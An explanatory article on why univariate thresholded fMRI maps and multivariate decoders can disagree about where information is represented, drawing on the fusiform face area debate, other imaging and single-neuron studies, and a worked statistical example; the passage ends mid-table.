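# Single-Unit Significance Maps and Multivariate Decoding: Why They Disagree About Where Information Is Represented

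## What do a thresholded map and a decoder each measure?

Researchers mostly use one of two kinds of analysis to find where a brain or an artificial neural network carries information about something, such as a face, a spoken word or the tense of a verb. In the first, they test each measured element separately, checking whether it responds differently to, say, faces and houses, and display only the elements whose test result passes a chosen cut-off. This display is a thresholded map, often seen in the press as a grey brain with a few coloured patches. In the second, they train a decoder, a statistical model that uses the responses of many elements together to predict which stimulus was on the screen or which task the person was doing.

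A thresholded map can show nothing in a brain region where a decoder, applied to the same recording, predicts the stimulus quite well. Such conflicts have contributed to a long dispute over whether the brain has areas devoted to faces. Understanding them requires knowing what each analysis computes, starting with its input data.

### Units, and what fMRI measures

The measured elements, or units, differ between fields. In recordings made with fine electrodes, the unit is a single neuron, and its response is usually its firing rate, the number of electrical pulses it emits per second. Ojemann, Ramsey and Ojemann (2013), in *Relation between functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and single neuron*, note that in humans such recordings come mostly from epilepsy patients whose seizures drugs do not control. In an artificial network, the unit is an artificial neuron, and its response is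 a number that the network computes by applying a simple function to a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. Researchers can read that number exactly for every unit and every input to the network, which they cannot do in a brain.

Most of the argument about maps and decoders developed in research using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), where the unit is a voxel, a small box of brain tissue containing very many neurons. *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* (Lindquist, 2008) gives typical voxel dimensions of 3 × 3 × 5 millimetres. A 64 × 64 × 30 grid contains 122,880 voxels. The scanner records an image of this size in about two seconds and takes between 100 and 2,000 images in an experiment, producing a time series for each voxel.

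The scanner detects changes in blood oxygenation through the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026) describe how this signal arises in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*. Active tissue consumes 10 to 15 percent more oxygen, but local blood flow rises by 30 to 50 percent, so more oxygen arrives than the tissue uses. The surplus flushes out deoxygenated haemoglobin. Because deoxygenated haemoglobin weakens the magnetic resonance signal, the signal then rises, typically by 0.6 to 0.8 percent of the baseline, and peaks four to six seconds after the neurons were active. The BOLD signal follows the input and local processing of neurons more closely than their firing.

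A voxel's signal can therefore miss selectivity that its individual neurons have. *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain* explains that selectivity, meaning a stronger response to one class of input than to others, shows up in fMRI only if a substantial number of neurons at one location share it. If a voxel held equal numbers of face-preferring and house-preferring neurons, its signal could be much the same for faces and houses.

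The sign of a BOLD change is a less reliable guide to metabolism than textbooks suggest. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic and a memory task and estimated oxygen consumption alongside the BOLD signal. In about 40 percent of the voxels with significant BOLD changes, oxygen consumption moved the opposite way. They estimated consumption by applying a model to MRI measurements rather than by using positron emission tomography, the accepted standard, so the exact share may well change. But *Task-evoked deactivations* reports a similar mismatch for glucose, whose consumption rose during a task in some regions where the BOLD signal stayed flat or fell. This matters more for maps than for decoders, because readers usually take a coloured patch to mean "more active here", while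 a decoder needs only a consistent difference in the signal between conditions.

### Building a thresholded map

Suppose a volunteer lies in the scanner and sees faces (condition A) and houses (condition B) in alternation. The analysis begins with one voxel and a regression model,

Y = Xβ + ε,

where Y is the voxel's time series, ε is noise, and each column of X is a time course that might help to explain Y. One column holds the signal one would expect if the voxel responded to faces: the on-off schedule of the face pictures, delayed and smeared to match the slow blood response. Another does the same for houses. Further columns absorb nuisances such as head movement and the slow drift of the scanner. Fitting the model gives a number β for each column, and two of these, β_A and β_B, are the estimates of how strongly the voxel responds to faces and to houses.

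The contrast is the difference β_A − β_B. On its own it says little, because a noisy voxel can produce a large difference by luck. So the researcher divides it by its standard error, which is the amount by which the estimate would typically vary if one repeated the experiment:

t = (β_A − β_B) / SE(β_A − β_B).

Suppose the difference is 0.3 in one voxel, with a standard error of 0.1, and 0.6 in another, with a standard error of 0.4. The t values are 3 and 1.5, so a map with a cut-off of 2.5 would show only the first voxel, even though its difference is half as large. The map shows the strength of the evidence for a difference rather than the size of the difference.

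The software then repeats this univariate test, a test of one unit by itself, at every voxel. Subedi, Rajakaruna and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health*, still call this voxel-by-voxel linear model the dominant framework of classical fMRI analysis. *The coordinate-based meta-analysis of neuroimaging data* (2016) puts the number of voxels in the brain at 100,000 or more, so every contrast requires that many tests. Even if the brain responded identically to faces and houses, a conventional 5 percent significance level would mark about 5,000 of 100,000 voxels as significant by chance.

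Researchers therefore have to correct for the number of tests. The crudest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so that each voxel must reach p < 0.0000005. Koc and colleagues describe the standard options. Family-wise error correction limits the probability of even one false positive anywhere in the brain. False discovery rate correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Cluster-based methods display only voxels in a connected group of some minimum size. The choice of method can change the map considerably.

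Voxels that pass the threshold are coloured and the rest are left blank. A coloured voxel's average responses to the two conditions differed by a lot relative to its noise. A blank voxel is harder to interpret, because it may respond identically to faces and houses, or the difference may be real but too small or too noisy to pass the threshold. The model may also fit badly. According to Lindquist, even a minor error in the assumed shape or timing of the response can greatly reduce statistical power, and the vast majority of studies at the time did not check for such errors.

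### Building a decoder

A decoder can use the same recording. For each trial, or each short block of trials, the researcher lists the responses of all the chosen units. This list is called a pattern. A pattern of two voxels is a point on a graph, with one voxel's response on each axis, and a pattern of 500 voxels is a point in a space with 500 axes. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, illustrate the idea with a volunteer who looks at blue circles and red squares. Each presentation contributes one point, and the analysis tests whether the circle points and the square points occupy different parts of the space.

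A linear decoder separates the two groups with a flat boundary: a straight line for two voxels, a plane for three, and the equivalent in higher dimensions. It has one weight per unit and computes a score,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where x₁ to xₙ are the responses in the pattern and b is a constant. If the score is positive the decoder predicts A, otherwise B. With weights of 1 and −1 on two voxels and b at zero, for example, it predicts "face" whenever the first voxel responds more than the second, however high or low both of them are. Training means finding weights that separate the labelled patterns as well as possible. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, give several reasons why most researchers stay with linear decoders when they want to interpret the result. These fit accidents of the data less readily than more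 flexible models, and they give a plausible lower bound on what another brain region could read out.

A decoder's accuracy on its training patterns shows little or nothing, because a linear decoder with more voxels than patterns can often classify its own training data perfectly even when the labels are random. Researchers therefore hold back some data and score the decoder on those. In fMRI, they commonly divide the data by run, a separate stretch of scanning within a session. With eight runs, they train the decoder on seven, predict the labels in the eighth, and repeat until each run has been the test run once. This procedure is called cross-validation, and the average share of correct predictions is the held-out accuracy.

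That accuracy must then be compared with chance, which is 50 percent for two equally frequent conditions. Twelve correct out of 20 is 60 percent, but guessing would do at least that well about one time in four. Sixty out of 100 is also 60 percent, but guessing would do at least that well only about 3 times in 100. These probabilities are a rough guide because they assume independent predictions, and Hebart and Baker caution that tests on cross-validated accuracies require extra scrutiny. If the accuracy is reliably above chance, we can conclude that the patterns contain some information that distinguishes the conditions. In work on artificial networks, the decoder is called a probe, and the patterns are the activations of artificial neurons.

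A decoder's accuracy locates information only to the set of units the decoder uses. A searchlight is a decoder that uses a small neighbourhood of voxels, such as the 33 voxels within 6 millimetres of a centre in *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex*. The researcher moves it across the brain and records its accuracy at each centre, which gives a map of local information rather than activation. A whole-brain decoder uses every voxel at once, so it can combine signals from distant regions, but it returns a single accuracy for the entire brain. Locating the information then requires further analysis, such as inspecting the weights.

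### Two questions

Researchers use a thresholded map to test whether each unit responds more to A than to B, and a decoder to test whether A and B can be told apart from the responses of these units taken together. The map is computed from the condition to the data, while the decoder works from the data back to the condition. Hebart and Baker argue that this apparently fundamental difference is mostly incidental. They count six differences between the two approaches and attribute the claimed advantages of decoding to two of them: analyzing many units jointly and looking for information rather than activation.

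A single unit can also do well on a significance map and still be nearly useless as a decoder on its own. If a voxel's average responses to faces and houses differ by a fifth of the trial-to-trial standard deviation, 1,000 independent trials of each kind give a t of about 4.5, which is strong evidence of a difference. Yet with normally distributed noise, the best possible guess from that voxel on any one trial is right only about 54 percent of the time.

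The contrast between activation-based and information-based reasoning goes back to Kriegeskorte and Bandettini, and later writers define it slightly differently. *Decoding the Brain* treats an analysis as activation-based if it averages the activity of all voxels in a region, and as information-based if it is sensitive to the pattern across them. Hebart and Baker base the distinction on how activity is interpreted. On the activation-based view, more activity means more engagement in the process under study, while on the information-based view any measurable difference between conditions counts as information, regardless of its direction. Their version suits voxel-by-voxel maps better because such maps need not average over a region.

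They illustrate it with an imaginary region that responds to faces, gratings, scrambled objects and an empty screen, and stops responding only when an object appears. Activation-based reasoning implies that this region represents anything except objects, while information-based reasoning implies that it is highly informative about them, since its lack of response perfectly indicates that an object is present.

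Whether a region is fully informative depends on the distinction being measured. If the five kinds of trial occur equally often, uncertainty about whether the current trial shows an object is 0.72 bits, and knowing the region's state removes all of it. Uncertainty about which of the five kinds is showing is 2.32 bits, and knowing the region's state removes the same 0.72 bits, or 31 percent, because that state doesn't distinguish faces from gratings.

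A single-unit test can detect this region, because the contrast of objects against everything else would give a large negative t. A map that displays decreases as well as increases would show it clearly. The researcher would miss the region only by displaying increases alone, or by taking the decrease to mean that the region has nothing to do with objects.

### Three senses of "represented here"

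Saying that a region represents faces can mean at least three things. It can mean that activity there differs between faces and other stimuli, which a thresholded map tests unit by unit. It can mean that someone with access to the activity could work out whether a face was present, which a decoder tests. Or it can mean that the rest of the system uses the activity as a sign of faces, for example to recognise a friend. Because neuroscientists often blur these meanings, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) set out to separate them in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, where they note that researchers are quite uncertain about which findings count as evidence of representation.

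In their scheme, a neural response is sensitive to a feature if it carries information about that feature, specific if it varies with little else, invariant if other features leave it unaffected, and functional if later stages of processing use it. The first two senses of "represented here" both fall under sensitivity. A reliable difference in one unit's average response is enough for a decoder to beat chance, though perhaps only barely. But a decoder can also succeed by combining units that would each fail a significance test alone.

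Sensitivity can also mislead us about what information is represented. In one example, a volunteer looks at apples of a variety in which the red ones tend to be ripe, so a response that tracks only colour appears to carry information about ripeness. A map and a decoder would both show this false effect. Using a set of apples in which colour and ripeness vary independently, including some ripe green ones, avoids the problem.

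Neither a thresholded map nor a decoder shows whether information is used. Pohl and colleagues describe an area whose responses correlate with a feature because activity spills over from a neighbouring area, although the area plays no part in processing that feature. Hebart and Baker likewise use "information" without implying that a region passes anything on to other regions or that behaviour depends on it. To establish use, researchers need other evidence, for instance from silencing the units and observing what the person, animal or network can no longer do.

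## Where have the two methods disagreed about real brains?

The best-known disagreement is about where the brain represents faces. A 1997 study using a contrast and a 2001 study using a decoder reached different conclusions, and both sides defended their interpretations for years.

### The fusiform face area

In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of them, one patch of cortex in the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the underside of the brain, responded significantly more to the faces. Neuroscientists now call this patch the fusiform face area, or FFA.

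One contrast leaves many explanations open. For example, people may pay more attention to faces, or the patch may respond to anything human. Kanwisher and colleagues therefore used the first contrast only to locate the patch in each person's brain, then ran new comparisons inside it. In five people, the patch responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses. In another five, it responded more to faces with the hair covered than to hands, including during a matching task that made people attend to both. Because they had located the patch in advance, they also did not have to correct for testing every voxel in the brain. They concluded that the patch has a selective role in perceiving faces.

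In *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, Kanwisher (2017) attributed the earlier paper's influence less to its particular findings than to this method of locating a region separately in each person, and to the picture of the mind that came out of it.

### Decoding without the most responsive voxels

*Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) tested whether the cortex around such patches also carries information about what a person is seeing. Six people looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled nonsense pictures. Each person did 12 runs, with one 24-second block of every category per run. The researchers analyzed ventral temporal cortex, a large area on the underside of the temporal lobe that includes the FFA, and kept only voxels whose responses differed significantly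 between categories.

Their decoder has no weights to train. They split each person's runs into odd and even and estimated the pattern for each category in each half, after subtracting each voxel's mean response across all the categories. They counted an identification as correct if, for example, the pattern for chairs in the even runs correlated better with the pattern for chairs in the odd runs than with the pattern for shoes. This procedure was right in 96 percent of comparisons, whereas guessing would be right in half.

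That could still be due to the FFA and a few patches like it. So for each pair of categories, they excluded every voxel that had responded most strongly to either one in either half of the data. Accuracy barely fell, to 94 percent. They also tried excluding the neighbours of those voxels, in case signal had leaked into adjacent tissue. This removed 58 percent of the voxels on average and left accuracy at 92 percent. Finally, they did the reverse and used only the voxels that responded most strongly to one category.

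| Voxels in the analysis of Haxby and colleagues | Volume (cm³) | Accuracy, all categories | Faces | Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All category-selective voxels | 22.9 | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Without those most responsive to the two categories compared | 15.4 | 94% | 100% | 90% |
| Only those most responsive to houses | 9.6 | 93% | 100% | 96% |
| Only those most responsive to faces | 3.1 | 83% | 94% | 70% |

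They also checked whether the decoder was relying on trivial features such as the brightness or contrast of the photographs. Using data from an earlier experiment, they matched patterns evoked by photographs of faces, houses and chairs to patterns evoked by line drawings of the same things. The matches were correct in 96 percent of comparisons, again without the most responsive voxels.

Haxby and colleagues use colour vision to explain how a weak response can carry information. A red light strongly drives the neurons that signal red against green, but whether it looks slightly orange or slightly violet depends on small responses in the neurons that signal yellow against blue. Discarding those small responses would lose the exact hue. On their account, a face or a shoe likewise corresponds to a whole pattern of large and small responses, and the strongest responses are only part of the code.

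### How far do the two results conflict?

The findings conflict less than the length of the argument suggests. Haxby and colleagues also found voxels that responded most to faces, and they acknowledge in a note that specialised regions could coexist with the broader organisation they propose. Kanwisher and colleagues had compared average responses, which doesn't test whether activity in other voxels could be used to identify a face, or activity in the FFA to distinguish a shoe from a chair.

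Every voxel in the 2001 decoder had already passed a significance test for some difference between the categories, so a thresholded map of that test would have shown the same large area. The decoder's result conflicts only with a map of one contrast, faces against objects.

The decoder's results do contradict a stronger claim that one might draw from the map, that the face area holds all the information about faces and represents nothing else. The first half of that claim looks wrong, because the decoder still identified faces without error after the voxels that responded most to faces were removed.

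The evidence against the second half is weaker. Within the face-preferring voxels, accuracy was above chance for every category except shoes, but each category's score is an average over its comparisons with the seven others. Suppose these voxels perfectly separated faces, houses and scrambled pictures from everything else, but could not tell cats, bottles, scissors, shoes and chairs apart. Each of those five categories would then score 100 percent in three comparisons and 50 percent in four, for an average of 71 percent. The actual scores for the five ranged from 70 to 81 percent, with standard errors of 9 to 16 points, so it is hard to conclude from them that the face-preferring voxels distinguish a shoe from a bottle.

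The evidence is much better for the wider cortex. When Haxby and colleagues limited their analysis to comparisons among bottles, scissors, shoes and chairs, and to voxels that responded most to something else, accuracy still ranged from 83 to 100 percent.

### The replies

In 2002 Spiridon and Kanwisher addressed the same problem in *How distributed is visual category information in human occipito-temporal cortex?*, and interpreted their results as support for specialised processing of faces. Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004) responded with a more flexible decoder in *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*. They trained a small artificial neural network on the voxel patterns, and it classified 83 percent of patterns outside the training set correctly. The network relied on largely the same voxels for every category, which they took as evidence against a separate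 face area. Cox and Rogers have since shown that conclusions of this kind depend on how a decoder selects its voxels.

Kanwisher still defended specialisation in a later review, *The fusiform face area* (Kanwisher and Yovel, 2006). Kanwisher and Yovel acknowledge the popular view that complex functions depend on distributed and overlapping networks, but argue that face perception is an exception, with a specialised network that it shares with few other functions, if any.

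Cowell and Cottrell later gave a reason to doubt that either set of decoding results could settle the matter. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, they trained a computational model on six categories of photographs from an earlier fMRI study and analysed its internal activations as if they were voxels. The model reproduced both the 2001 results and the apparently contradictory 2002 results, although it had no module specialised for faces. The findings that people cite in favour of a face module are therefore weak evidence for one, though this doesn't show that the brain lacks such a module.

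Other researchers accepted that the patch exists but disputed its function. Gauthier and colleagues proposed that the FFA serves expert recognition of individual items in any category, and reported that it also responds to cars and birds in people who know them well. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, a 2013 review, describes how the evidence on this question shifted back and forth. A high-resolution study found parts of the FFA selective for things other than faces. Scrutiny of work in this area then led to a partial retraction in one case, and later studies, some with voxels of one cubic millimetre, again reported responses to several kinds of stimulus.

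At a coarser scale, the preference for faces still appears only around the original patch, the fusiform face area (FFA). *Distinct response properties between the FFA to faces and the PPA* (2022) measured average responses in small regions along a line from the FFA to the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds strongly to houses and scenes. Faces evoked a significantly larger response in only three of these regions in the left hemisphere and six in the right, all close to the FFA's peak. The preference for houses extended across 18 regions on the left and 14 on the right.

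Haxby and colleagues acknowledged that prosopagnosia, the loss of face recognition after brain damage, was a difficulty for their view. If information about faces is spread so widely, it is unclear why any injury would affect faces in particular. They replied that the injuries tend to be large and that nobody had shown that damage to the face-preferring patch was the critical part. Electrical stimulation of the face areas has since provided more direct evidence on that point.

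### Gambles, mirror reading and a red tie

Faces evoke large responses, so a univariate test can easily detect them. Many other comparisons used subtler conditions, and some applied both methods to the whole brain.

Jimura and Poldrack (2012), in *Analyses of regional-average activation and multivoxel pattern information tell complementary stories*, reanalysed recordings of people deciding whether to accept gambles with varying possible gains and losses. They used both a univariate analysis and a searchlight to look for effects of the size of the gain and of the loss. The maps overlapped in places, but in many regions the strength of the univariate effect was uncorrelated with the strength of the decoding effect, and the searchlight tended to be more sensitive. Jimura and Poldrack suggested that the univariate analysis mostly picks up how strongly a region as a whole engages in the task,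 while decoding picks up distributed codes. One would expect the two strengths to correlate if decoding were just a more powerful version of the same test.

A searchlight can succeed over so much of the brain that it barely narrows down where the information is. In *The neural basis of task switching changes with skill acquisition* (2014), people practised reading mirror-reversed text. After training, activity related to switching into mirror reading had fallen in one small region deep in the brain, the putamen. A searchlight distinguished mirror-reading trials from plain-reading trials above chance in most of the brain's grey matter before training, and in somewhat less of it afterwards. The results differ partly because the contrast isolated switching, while the decoder compared two kinds of reading.

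In another study, *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021) had 32 people read very short stories that differed by only a few words between conditions. In one version, Kevin walks into his closet and notices a bright red tie, so the tie attracts his attention. In another, he looks for the tie, so he directs his attention himself. The study tested whether activity in brain regions involved in thinking about other people's minds reflects this difference.

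They tested six such regions. The decoder predicted the type of attention better than chance in only one, the left temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Its accuracy there was 52.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval 50.7 to 55.2), and the result survived correction for testing six regions. The univariate contrast showed no significant difference in either direction anywhere in the brain, even at an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001.

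The decoding effect is tiny, so it is limited evidence that decoders are more sensitive. Each person read 80 of these stories, and 52.9 percent accuracy means about 42 correct, compared with 40 from guessing. The comparison with the whole-brain contrast was also slightly uneven, because the contrast had to pass a cut-off of 0.001, which the decoding result would have missed with its uncorrected p value of 0.0046. The comparison inside the six regions is fairer, and there the contrast found no significant effect.

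When Guterstam and colleagues moved a searchlight across the whole brain, no cluster survived correction. The best cluster reached 53.7 percent accuracy, and its peak was 20 millimetres from the centre of the region where decoding had succeeded. Decoding was again significant with three other published definitions of the left temporo-parietal junction, but these tests used the same people and scans, so they show only that the result does not depend on the region's exact boundaries. This part of the brain probably contains some information about the type of attention, but the information's location is much less certain than a single named region suggests.

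*Neural Correlates of Subliminal Language Processing* (2014) describes a similar case with a more direct comparison. The experimenters showed 15 people meaningful sentences and nonwords without their being aware of them. Patterns in two regions of the left hemisphere distinguished the sentences from the nonwords. When the experimenters gave the classifier only each region's average signal, the best accuracy in any region was 53.7 percent, which was not significant after correction, although 52.9 percent was significant in the attention study. Whether an accuracy this low is significant depends on how many people took part, how much they varied and how many regions the researchers tested.

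### Single neurons

A voxel contains so many neurons that either method can miss what individual cells are doing. Discover's *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA* describes how Dubois and colleagues studied face-selective cortex in monkeys with both fMRI and electrodes. A decoder using the fMRI patterns could distinguish with high accuracy between a face seen from the front and one turned 45 degrees to the side. It could not identify whose face it was, even though electrodes in the same cortex recorded single neurons that responded selectively to particular identities. Only one monkey supplied both kinds of recording, so differences between the animals may explain some of the discrepancy. Even so, if a decoder fails on voxels, that is poor evidence that the region lacks the information.

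The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, recorded single neurons on a far larger scale. Its 2025 *Nature* paper, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, reports recordings from 621,733 neurons in 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. The mice saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre for a reward. The researchers tested each neuron individually, trained decoders on the neurons in each area, fitted encoding models that predict a neuron's firing from trial events, and traced how each population's joint activity changed over time.

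How far a signal spread depended heavily on the variable. Information about the visual stimulus was relatively confined, appearing briefly in the classical visual areas and then in midbrain and hindbrain regions that also reflected the animal's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread. Because a mouse reports its choice by moving, a decoder that predicts the choice from some area may be detecting preparation for the movement rather than the decision itself.

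### More activity and less information

Studies of ageing show how the two methods can support opposite conclusions. Older adults often show more prefrontal activity during memory tasks than younger adults, and one explanation is that the front of the brain is compensating for decline elsewhere. In *Increased Prefrontal Activity with Aging Reflects Nonspecific Neural Responses Rather than Compensation* (2018), a univariate analysis seemed to support this explanation, since the extra prefrontal activity for pictures that people later remembered grew with age. A multivariate analysis of the same regions suggested otherwise, because the set of voxels that helped predict later memory became less spread out with age, whereas compensation should have recruited more of them.

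Aldegheri, Gayet and Peelen (2026), in *Dynamic context–based updating of object representations in the visual cortex*, found a similar disagreement in vision. Thirty-five people watched a room rotate while a screen hid the bed or couch in it. When the object reappeared, it had either turned with the room or ended up at the wrong angle. A decoder trained on separate runs distinguished wide from narrow views of the object better when the angle was right, but only in early visual cortex, where average activity did not differ between the two conditions. The whole-brain map showed no region that responded more to objects at the right angle, and several that responded more to those at the wrong angle, mainly in parietal cortex. Early visual cortex therefore carried a clearer signal about the shape of the expected object, although the map alone would suggest that the brain does more with the unexpected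 one. These results are compatible because the map compared right with wrong angles, while the decoder compared wide with narrow shapes.

### When the univariate test finds more

Decoders are not always more sensitive than contrast maps. *Identifying brain regions engaged in visual emotional process*, a student conference poster by Yin, Villegas Botero and colleagues (2026), compared the two methods on scans of 20 people looking at pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. It used two searchlight decoders, one trained within each person and the other across people. The contrast maps showed significant effects in regions including the amygdala and hippocampus, neither of which is on the list of areas where the two decoders agreed. Across voxels, the contrast maps correlated with the within-person decoder's maps at only 0.34 to 0.37, while the two decoders' maps correlated with each other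 at 0.63 to 0.66.

Some of that low agreement may arise because a contrast has a sign and an accuracy does not. A voxel that responds much less to pleasant pictures would have a strongly negative contrast but could have a high accuracy. Such voxels lower the correlation even though both methods have detected the same thing, unless one first takes the absolute value of the contrast.

*Neural correlates of kinematic features of passive finger movement* (Pamplona, Sulzer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods in more detail. A robot moved each participant's right thumb and index finger apart or together while they lay relaxed in the scanner. The movements varied in amplitude (how far the fingers travelled), velocity and direction. Nineteen people took part in an experiment with three amplitudes and three velocities, and 22 others took part in one with two of each and longer pauses. Pamplona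 and colleagues applied the same corrected threshold to the searchlight and univariate maps for every feature.

| Feature | Experiment | Largest searchlight cluster (voxels) | Largest univariate cluster (voxels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | 1 | 777 | 165 |
| Amplitude | 2 | 6,400 | 50 |
| Direction | 1 | 581 | 133 |
| Direction | 2 | none | none |
| Velocity | 1 | none | none |
| Velocity | 2 | none | 79 |

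The searchlight identified a clearly larger area than the univariate test for amplitude, and for direction in the first experiment. For velocity in the second experiment, the searchlight found nothing, while the univariate test found a cluster in the part of the cortex that receives sensation from the hand and a smaller one in the precuneus, which is further back and near the midline.

The methods also disagreed about some of the six regions that Pamplona and colleagues chose in advance from earlier literature. In the first experiment, both methods detected an effect of movement amplitude in the primary sensory cortex opposite the moving hand. Only the decoder detected one in the secondary sensory cortex, on both sides. Only the univariate test detected one in the thalamus and the cerebellum, where average activity changed with the size of the movement. A researcher who used only one method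 would have missed two regions that the other detected.

The velocity result needs some caution because a faster movement over the same distance also takes less time, which makes velocity hard to separate from duration. Pamplona and colleagues corrected for duration and found more activity for slower movements. An earlier analysis of the same recordings handled duration differently and reached a different result, so the cluster that only the univariate test found may depend on how duration is handled.

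## How can the same data give an empty map and a successful decoder?

These disagreements can arise even when researchers do both analyses correctly. A small worked example shows how a decoder can succeed in a region where no single unit passes a significance test and fail in a region where one unit passes easily.

### A hundred weak units

Suppose a researcher records 100 units while a person sees 40 faces and 40 houses. Every unit responds slightly more to faces, by 0.2 standard deviations of its response across trials of the same kind. The noise is independent, so one unit's random variation can't be used to predict another's.

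For each unit, the difference between two averages of 40 trials has a standard error of √(1/40 + 1/40), or about 0.22 standard deviations. The expected t is therefore 0.2/0.22, or about 0.9, but a unit needs a t of about 3.4 to pass a two-sided threshold of p < 0.001. On average, noise will lift fewer than one of the 100 units above that threshold, and the map will be blank in nearly half of such experiments.

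Suppose the researcher adds up all 100 responses on each trial. The difference between faces and houses grows a hundredfold, from 0.2 to 20, but the noise grows only tenfold because independent errors partly cancel. The average sums for the two conditions therefore differ by two standard deviations of the summed noise. A cut-off halfway between these averages is one standard deviation from each, so a normally distributed sum falls on the correct side 84 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a single unit.

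### The general formula

Adding the responses works here because every unit has the same effect and the same noise. In general, a decoder should give some units more weight than others. Let δ be the list of each unit's difference in mean response between the two conditions, and Σ the noise covariance, a table with each unit's noise variance σᵢ² on the diagonal and the shared noise of each pair of units elsewhere. A univariate test of unit i depends only on δᵢ/σᵢ and the number of trials.

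With weights w, a linear decoder's average scores for the two conditions differ by wᵀδ, and the noise in its score has variance wᵀΣw. The best weights make the difference as large as possible relative to the noise. These are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, and with them the squared ratio of difference to noise is

D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

Statisticians call D the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far apart the two average patterns lie, in standard deviations of noise. If the two conditions are equally frequent and have normally distributed noise with the same covariance, the best possible accuracy is

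accuracy = Φ(D/2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Under these assumptions, even a nonlinear decoder cannot do better.

With independent noise the formula reduces to a sum,

D² = (δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … + (δₙ/σₙ)².

In the example, the sum is 100 × 0.04 = 4, so D is 2 and the accuracy is Φ(1), or 84 percent. Real voxels share noise, which can make D larger or smaller than this calculation gives. *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* (2017) reports that decoders are highly sensitive to this shared noise.

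Because D² adds up contributions from all the units, accuracy falls slowly as units are lost. The ideal decoder would still reach 81 percent accuracy without 20 of the 100 units, and 76 percent without half. This helps explain why Haxby and colleagues lost so little accuracy when they excluded more than half of their voxels.

The same evidence is present in the t values behind the blank map. If the region did not distinguish faces from houses at all, the squares of its 100 t values would add up to about 103, give or take 15. In the example they add up to about 185, which is very unlikely by chance. In *Analyzing for information, not activation, to exploit high-resolution fMRI*, Kriegeskorte and Bandettini (2007) use this idea to map information by computing a t map from unsmoothed data, squaring every value, and averaging the squares within a small sphere around each voxel. They note that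 this method is equivalent to a searchlight that measures the plain distance between the two average patterns, and it needs no trained decoder or held-out data.

### The cost of estimating the weights

The 84 percent is an upper limit because a researcher has to estimate the true differences. A simple decoder weights each unit by its observed difference between the conditions. In the example, the true difference is 0.2 and the error in estimating it is typically 0.22, so about 19 of the 100 weights will have the wrong sign.

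Measured in units of noise, the average scores for faces and houses differ by wᵀδ, which is about 4. The variance of the noise in the score is the sum of the squared weights. The true differences contribute 4 to that sum and the estimation errors contribute 100 × 0.05 = 5, for a total of 9. The effective separation is therefore 4/√9, or 1.33, instead of the 2 it would be without estimation errors. This reduces accuracy on new trials to about 75 percent.

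If the researcher divides the recording into eight runs and trains the decoder on seven at a time, accuracy drops slightly further, to 74 percent, or about 59 correct predictions out of 80. If the predictions are independent, guessing would do this well less than once in 10,000 experiments. The decoder therefore provides strong evidence of a difference in a region where the map is blank or nearly blank.

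With more data, the disagreement goes away:

| Trials per condition | Expected t in each unit | Units passing p < 0.001 | Accuracy with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | fewer than 1 | 75% |
| 160 | 1.8 | 6 or 7 | 81% |
| 400 | 2.8 | 32 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 88 | 84% |

The region is the same in every row, but a researcher with 40 trials might conclude that it carries information only in its overall pattern, while one with 1,000 trials would find nearly every unit significant. An empty map and a successful decoder may therefore mean only that the experiment had too few trials to detect the effects in individual units.

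The map can also show an effect that the decoder misses, because the decoder has to estimate many weights. Suppose only one of the 100 units distinguishes faces from houses, with a difference of one standard deviation. Its expected t is about 4.5, so it will usually pass the threshold and appear on the map as a single bright spot. A decoder that used only this unit would be right 69 percent of the time. The simple decoder also gives weight to chance differences in the other 99 units, which lowers its accuracy to about 58 percent. In 80 trials, guessing would do that well about one time in ten, so the decoder's result isn't clear evidence of an effect. A decoder that selected units or limited their weights could do better.

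### Effects with mixed signs

In the original example, a region average works better than a trained decoder. The average of the 100 responses contains the same information as their sum, so the conditions differ by two standard deviations and a t-test on the average gives a t-value of about 9. Classifying trials by the average reaches the full 84 percent accuracy because only the cut-off has to be estimated. The trained decoder reaches 75 percent because it has to learn from noisy data that all the weights should be equal.

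Now suppose that half of the units respond more to houses, by the same 0.2 standard deviations. The positive and negative effects cancel, so the average no longer differs between the conditions. The decoder is unaffected because it can give those units negative weights, and D² depends on the squares of the differences. The table below shows intermediate cases, still with 40 trials per condition.

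| Units that prefer faces | Units that prefer houses | Expected t for the average | Accuracy from the average | Accuracy with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 8.9 | 84% | 75% |
| 90 | 10 | 7.2 | 79% | 75% |
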